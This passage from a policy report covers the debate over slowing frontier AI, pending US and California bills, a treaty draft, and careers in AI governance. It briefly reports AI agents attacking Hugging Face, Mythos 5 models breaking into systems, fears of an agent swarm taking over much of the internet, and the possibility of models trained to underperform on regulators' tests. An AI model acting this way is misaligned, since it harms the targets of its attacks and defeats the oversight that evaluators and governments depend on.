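Amodei is the most prominent person to adopt this view recently. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI would behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

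Two events persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also argues that societies need time to decide how to use the technology. Events in 2026 support this. The EU began enforcing its AI Act's rules for frontier models two years after the Act came into force, while Anthropic released three such models in ten weeks.

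Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get access similar to that of each company's employees, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably, which suggests that the leading companies might accept a limit that bound all of them.

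### The case against

Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs the campaign committee Leading the Future, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths. Amodei takes this objection seriously; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The disagreement is over how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. About 60 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. Even if AI could have prevented every death during the year of delay, which is far more than anyone expects, the delay would be worth it if it lowered extinction risk by one percentage point. If it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth it only if it led to fewer than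 about 800,000 deaths.

The most common objection in Washington is that less careful rivals would catch up. Vice President JD Vance raised it in a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, asking whether China would pause if America did. The lead-spending example shows that whether rivals catch up depends on the length of the pause. A three-month American pause might leave most of the industry's advantage over China intact if security held, but a two-year pause would not. Supporters of a long pause therefore need an agreement with China that inspectors can verify.

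Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised another problem in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which is that chips and ideas would keep accumulating during a pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended. The growth rate that Heim and Koessler found implies that if governments froze the size of training runs for a year while factories kept making chips, developers could quadruple that size on the day the freeze ended. Their new models would be no larger than they would have been without the freeze, but researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from. Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit in steps, or by limiting chip production too.

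Belrose also argued that alignment research needs new models to study. Amodei answers that today's models already provide more material than researchers have had time to examine. The break-ins seem to support him, since Anthropic still has no single explanation for Mythos 5's behavior.

Finally, limits on AI give governments a lot of power. Ball complains that the United States has had an informal licensing system since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on what the state may do. A president with a legal right to halt any model could use that right against a company that had refused a military contract. But the June order showed that a president can already do much of this under export law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would confirm that power but also restrict it.

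Leaving the pace to companies is a problem because a limit that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A month after the essay, the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public, and Hashim argued that it could prevent stronger regulation later. Amodei does ask governments to make his rules binding, so his position is closer to Karpf's than Karpf's title implies.

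### The proposals and the calendar

The draft SAFE AI Act contains the first federal language aimed directly at the speed of AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Limits on resources would be much easier to enforce. Officials can count chips and hours of computation, but there is no agreed unit of capability, and a company could train its models to do worse on whichever test the government chose.

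Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, wants emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The limits on growth, by contrast, are subject to the draft's 18-month delay.

California may move sooner. On December 7, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 1, 2027, they could use only a set share of their computing power for that research and would have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate it. The bill leaves both the share and the waiting period blank for now.

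Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could gain a year at the very best. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, and they have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. They still list serious weaknesses:

- Models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations are exempt, so companies could do their research with smaller models, which keep getting better.
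- Independent checks on how companies use their computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Developers could choose how to measure their own computing power.
- A startup could use a large developer's newest model for research without waiting, and the results might find their way back.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year ago because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. The April date is ambitious because most California laws take effect the following January, and an earlier start normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A federal law could also displace the bill. The Great American AI Act's three-year preemption clause might conflict with it if Congress revived that draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

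Some proposals would stop development instead of slowing it. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a federal bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A ban in one country would leave other countries free to continue.

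The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's current threshold, and require monitoring of many smaller ones. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Such research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can do it on a whiteboard. The institute concedes in the draft that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

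The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, makes these timetables look slow. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by May 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, its limits on growth would begin in July 2028, 14 months after Kokotajlo's date. SB 27 would start one month before it.

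The forecasts could easily be wrong. The group shortened them sharply in a single update, and its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. If the forecasts are two years too early, even the SAFE AI Act's slower provisions would have time to work. If they are right, the only ways to slow AI development by May will probably be the companies' own delays, export controls and perhaps SB 27, unless Congress passes emergency powers unusually fast.

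## Who gets hired, and how do people choose among these jobs?

No degree or licence qualifies someone for AI governance work on catastrophic risk. People come to it from politics, law, engineering and the civil service. Many newcomers arrive through a fellowship, which is a paid placement or research project lasting from nine weeks to two years.

### Fellowships

The Horizon Fellowship, whose donors have drawn criticism, places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants for 2027 answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, approach possible hosts in April and May, and usually start in the summer. Nearly all find a host, which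 directs their work while Horizon pays them. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks.

GovAI's fellowship is shorter and lets people choose their own project. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* says the research track suits people who expect to produce or use policy analysis. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invites people with experience in communications, advocacy, operations or fundraising.

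MATS is mainly a technical research programme but also has tracks in policy and technical governance. Each cohort pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and around 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* The stipends in the table come from AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

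| | Horizon | GovAI (London) | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, who may get a second term | 3 months | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Pay | Base salary of $78,000 (junior), $130,000 or at least $190,000 (senior), plus $17,000 in place of benefits | £12,000, travel support and weekday lunches | $1,250 a week, with housing or a housing stipend |
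| Who can apply | People with expertise in a technology; no policy experience needed | Early-career people and experienced professionals; visa sponsorship available | Researchers; visa sponsorship available |
| Acceptance rate | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | About 5% |
| Where alumni went | Over 90% moved into full-time policy and government roles | Washington think tanks, among others; some founded organisations | About 80% of those from before 2025 work on AI safety |

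Horizon's salaries appear to be yearly rates, so a junior fellow would earn about $39,000 in six months.

The alumni figures for Horizon and MATS come from the programmes themselves. They show that fellows tend to stay in the field, but not that the fellowship is the reason, because people who apply for a year in Washington already want to work in policy. In a hand count of 647 alumni from nine programmes, most of them technical or mixed, 11% went on to another fellowship. About 30 seemed to be working at frontier developers outside the safety teams, which donors presumably did not intend.

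Programmes turn away most applicants. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, accepts around 3%, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. Its 129 alumni have gone to organisations including AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind, and a few have founded their own.

An application can be worth making even when the odds are low. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for the decision. Suppose an application takes five hours and the applicant values an hour at £20. The application then costs £100, so at a 3.5% chance of success it is worth making if a place is worth more than about £2,900. GovAI's stipend is four times that, though someone with a job would have to give up wages to take it. If the applicant hates applications enough to value the time at £200 an hour, the place would have to be worth nearly £29,000.

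### Other ways in

Working on a campaign is one of the oldest routes to a job in Congress. Candidates who win may hire campaign workers for their new office. Members elected in November take office on January 3, so many are hiring now. 80,000 Hours describes a common next step, in which an aide to a member active on AI builds experience and contacts, then moves to a committee.

Junior think-tank posts are open to many non-citizens and give people time to learn a subject, publish under their own name and meet officials. Lawyers can draft bills, handle a company's compliance or study whether a rule would survive in court. The Institute for Law & AI runs a fellowship for them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists it among the most competitive in policy, though the piece's author sorted the programmes with Claude's help and says the result is based partly on feel.

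Engineers and scientists can move into governance with the knowledge they already have. 80,000 Hours thinks a job that proves someone understands AI is often worth more than a general policy background. An engineer who has built evaluations can do the same work at a testing institute and later advise the officials who use the results.

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level federal job as a first step, because promotion to an influential post takes so long. A civil servant who is already senior can move to AI without starting again. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, also run by Horizon, places experienced professionals in federal offices for a year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). People who need a few months' income while they change fields can apply to another Horizon programme, described in La Follette School's *Apply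 by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

State governments get less attention than the federal government, and 80,000 Hours considers their jobs less competitive. It names California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the states where these jobs matter most. A few people start an organisation instead of applying for jobs. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) offers them a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding. Its alumni founded the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety.

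Most of these routes depend on knowing people. 80,000 Hours says it is not unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington to have 20 to 30 conversations over coffee.

### What are employers short of?

There is very little public evidence on who gets hired or how people choose among these jobs. A review of the field's hiring needs, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work on catastrophic risk. Its author guessed that the number of people who finish one each year is in the mid-hundreds. By comparison, technical programmes were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

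According to the review, employers most want experienced political operators and people who understand both policy and the technical side. Someone who understands both could, for example, explain to a committee why a safety test might miss a dangerous ability, then write the clause that deals with it. A political operator knows which member's objection will defeat the clause and whom to call about it.

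The claim about what employers want rests partly on unpublished data. The most thorough public account the author could find dated from 2023, before most governments had hired anyone. The author had been in the field for four months and was less sure about governance than about any other part of the review. The conclusion may still be right, and it fits the trouble CAISI and the European AI Office have had finding experts, but the evidence is too weak to be a reason for choosing a degree.

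The estimated number of fellowship graduates per year is almost as large as the whole field was in 2025, when McAleese counted about 500 full-time governance workers. At 30% growth, a field that size adds 150 posts a year, so three graduates might be competing for each new post, along with applicants who never did a fellowship. The real ratio is probably lower, since some graduates already have jobs and others go to congressional offices or agencies that McAleese left out.

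Employers can struggle to hire even when many people apply. Several governance fellowships received a very large number of applications but admitted fewer people than they had room for. They may have found too few good candidates, or they may have overlooked some because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend only minutes on each.

### Citizenship, clearances and party

Most federal jobs require American citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire permanent residents, though 80,000 Hours warns that those jobs are even harder for non-citizens to get. The Rapid Response Fellowship accepts only citizens and prefers people with a security clearance, according to Opportunity Desk.

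A security clearance lets someone see classified information. It can take many months to get and depends on a background investigation. Current illegal drug use, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it, generally rules a person out. Past use can also cause problems, so using drugs now could hurt someone's chances of getting an intelligence or defence job in five years.

Governance jobs are also concentrated in a few expensive cities. American federal policy is made mainly in Washington and European policy in Brussels, and being able to attend meetings at short notice is an advantage in both. The three-month fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a partial exception. In 2026, fellows could work remotely after a residency of about two weeks in Washington, according to Opportunities for Africans.

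Party affiliation is a barrier that technical researchers rarely face. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and political appointments usually go to supporters of the president's party. Past ties to one party, including donations, can rule someone out of many jobs on the other side. When their party loses the presidency, appointees may wait four or eight years for it to win again, often working at a think tank or a government contractor.

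Credentials matter more for promotion than for a first job. Horizon asks for proof of expertise, which can include policy writing or serious self-study, and has placed historians and doctors. Government employers often require or strongly prefer a law degree, a doctorate or a master's in policy for senior posts.

### What the jobs pay

Advertisements on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in summer 2026 suggest that the US government pays experienced people about as much as nonprofits do. The jobs included leading a federal AI policy team at the Office of Management and Budget, research fellowships at GovAI, which are permanent despite the name, and a strategist's job at Future Matters, which helps governance groups coordinate. The company figure is the IAPP's 2025 median pay for people who worked only on AI governance, nearly all of them outside frontier developers.

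| Post | Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Senior strategist | Nonprofit | $132,675 |
| Research fellow, Washington | Nonprofit | $134,500–$170,000 |
| Research fellow, London | Nonprofit | £84,000–£103,500 (about $112,000–$138,000) |
| Federal AI policy team lead | Government | $169,279 |
| AI governance specialist | Mostly ordinary companies | $151,800 (median) |

These jobs differ in seniority, so the table is only a rough guide. Frontier developers probably pay their governance staff much more, because they compete with technology companies and law firms for staff and can offer shares. The shares may be worth more than the salary, which also makes the job harder to leave. California requires most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, so applicants there can check the salary but not the value of the shares.

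Government jobs used to make up for lower pay with security, but many AI specialists lost that security in early 2025. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, about a quarter of the federal government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation when the mass dismissals began, and probationary staff are much easier to fire. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 through firings and resignations.

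### Does government service redirect a career?

Government jobs may not usually lead to a different career, though some people take them for that reason. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former federal chief AI officers, found that the job tended to reinforce the careers they already had.

Travis Hoppe, for example, studied protein folding at the National Institutes of Health, moved into data analysis there, and became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*, he is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue, so he has stayed in much the same line of work since leaving government.

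The study is small, and chief AI officers are an unusual group. They are senior people who manage how their own agency uses AI, which has little to do with regulating frontier models. A year with a Senate committee might do more to change the career of a 28-year-old engineer, who is less established. The finding is most useful as a warning to mid-career people that government service will probably add to what they already do and may not open a new field.

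It also gives little information about how often officials leave for the companies they once dealt with. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists former officials who now have ties to the AI industry. The list shows that such moves happen, but not how common they are, because it leaves out everyone who went somewhere else.

### Who would otherwise get the job?

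A person's contribution in a job is the difference between what they do and what the person hired in their place would have done. Someone can therefore contribute far more by taking a post that would otherwise stay unfilled than by taking one with many applicants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana has offers from a think tank and a state agency. At the think tank she would do work worth 100 units a year, and if she declined, Ben, the runner-up, would do work worth 95. At the agency her work would be worth 60, but the post would otherwise stay empty. If Ana's contribution is the difference between her work and what would be done without her, she contributes 5 units a year at the think tank and 60 at the agency, even though her work at the think tank would be worth more.

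The calculation leaves out what happens to Ben. Suppose that if Ana takes the think-tank job, he goes to the agency and does work worth 55.

| | Think tank | Agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana stays out of the field | Ben, 95 | Empty | 95 |
| Ana joins the think tank | Ana, 100 | Ben, 55 | 155 |
| Ana joins the agency | Ben, 95 | Ana, 60 | 155 |

Ana now adds 60 units whichever job she takes. If Ben would instead leave the field after losing the think-tank job, she adds only 5 by taking it. If both outcomes are equally likely, she adds 32.5 on average. So the answer depends mostly on what the rejected candidate would do next, which applicants almost never know.

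The reasoning can fail in other ways. Even with 300 applicants, an employer may think only one could do the job. An employer with money to spare may hire both finalists, so neither displaces the other. A job may be empty for a good reason, such as a bad manager or a lack of real authority, in which case Ana's 60 units are unrealistic. And if every strong candidate avoided popular jobs because they expected someone nearly as good to take them, only much weaker candidates would be left to fill those jobs.

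The comparison is still useful when one job would clearly go unfilled. An applicant can ask the employer how long the post has been open and what will happen if they turn it down. The comparison also matters when the likely replacement would do harm, because the difference between the two candidates can then be larger than the value of everything the better one produces.

### Ways to do harm

A mistaken law is harder to correct than a mistaken think-tank report and may stay in force for years. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of accidental harm higher in US government than in most other governance work, and describes three ways such harm can occur.

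People can make AI safety a partisan issue, which leads opponents to dismiss it without considering the arguments. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern. Officials had their own reasons for it, and no single careless adviser caused it. But an aide with well-known ties to the movement may give the other side an easy reason to ignore a sound amendment.

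People can also reassure the public when they shouldn't. Anthropic first treated its models' break-ins mainly as operational failures, and anyone who relied on that view until the company revised it in September would have underestimated the problem. Anthropic published the correction itself, but many organisations would not have, so officials who repeat a company's early findings can't count on the company to correct them.

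The third danger is blocking technology that would do a lot of good. The export-control order of June 2026 briefly blocked Mythos 5 for organisations that were using it to fix software flaws. The harm was probably limited, but a badly drafted statute could block useful technology for years.

80,000 Hours recommends that people rule out actions that might have a big negative effect, get training and learn from others in the field, and take on only as much influence as their abilities justify. The first rule is hard to follow literally, because almost any binding law might do serious harm. In practice it probably means finding out who would be hurt if a draft law were wrong, showing it to an expert from the other party, and making it easy to amend. The last rule is difficult because offices with few experts quickly give new staff a lot of influence, whether or not they are ready.

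### Governance or technical research?

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, and technical safety research dropped to second. Its earlier guide, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, had stressed how uncertain people were about which strategies would work. By 2024 the organisation saw more concrete proposals and many more jobs. It also knew of people with strong technical records who were choosing governance because they thought they could do more good there.

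Its other reasons have held up unevenly. One was that governments were readier to act than before, but within five months California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked the Biden order on AI. Two years later that judgment looks better, because SB 53 is in force, Europe can impose fines and Congress has three serious bills before it. Another reason was that industry was pushing back against regulation, which the campaign money of 2025 and 2026 has confirmed.

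80,000 Hours also argued that governance can address dangers other than misalignment, and that even a technical breakthrough would need rules to ensure every developer used it. The break-ins have since strengthened the case for such rules. The claim that governance was the less developed field is harder to judge. The two workforces were fairly close in size in McAleese's 2025 count, at 500 and 600, but technical fellowships train several times as many people as governance fellowships.

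The organisation's current position is less explicit. In September 2026, its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed governance first among AI careers and technical research second. This is a list of options, so the order may or may not be a ranking. 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2024 was Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the governance field, and the organisation disclosed this in the announcement.

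Most people's own abilities should matter more than the ranking. A good negotiator who can't program, for example, would gain little from forcing a move into technical work. 80,000 Hours said in 2024 that technical research would easily be many people's best option. A technical researcher can often find out within weeks whether an idea works, while someone in government may spend three years on a law and never learn whether it helped. Citizenship and party affiliation also matter less in technical work, and it is easier to move from research into policy than the other way. A good engineer who is undecided therefore loses little by starting with evaluations.

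### Short timelines and junior jobs

Someone accepted for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship will start work that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will exist by then. A policy master's that begins in autumn 2027 usually ends in 2029, and a law degree in 2030.

Whether a two-year degree is worthwhile depends on *T*, the number of years left in which someone's work can affect the outcome. If the degree makes them 50% more useful afterwards, they contribute 1.5 × (*T* − 2) with it and *T* without it, so it is worthwhile only if *T* is more than six. If it doubles their usefulness, *T* has to be more than four. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, most people should skip the degree. But those forecasts may be wrong, and useful work won't necessarily stop when the AI it predicts arrives. Governments may then need more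 people than ever to apply the rules, including people with the credentials for senior posts.

AI is also taking over tasks that junior staff learn from. A fellow at California's Department of Technology summarises public comments, and a policy assistant at a nonprofit writes briefing books. Current models can produce a decent first draft of either in minutes. People are still needed to hold security clearances, build a senator's trust over several years and take the blame for a wrong figure.

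It isn't clear how many junior jobs this will remove. Congressional offices have fixed budgets and far more work than their staff can do, so an aide with a good model may simply cover more subjects. Think tanks have more freedom to hire one experienced researcher instead of three assistants. In technical work, the spring review forecast a fall in demand for juniors, partly because there are too few senior people to supervise them.

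Training programmes have started seeking older applicants. Horizon added a senior level for 2027, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, and cleverhack lists a new fellowship for senior security professionals. Beginners can still get in, but they will probably need to show judgment that a model lacks, such as noticing that a definition in a draft exempts the company it was meant to cover. Offices that let AI write all the first drafts will have to teach that skill another way, or they will run out of experienced staff later.

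Most people who worry about AI will never hold one of these jobs. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that they still have influence, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. People can call their representative now, without first getting a fellowship. Wiblin thinks the public as a whole could have a larger effect than the AI companies.
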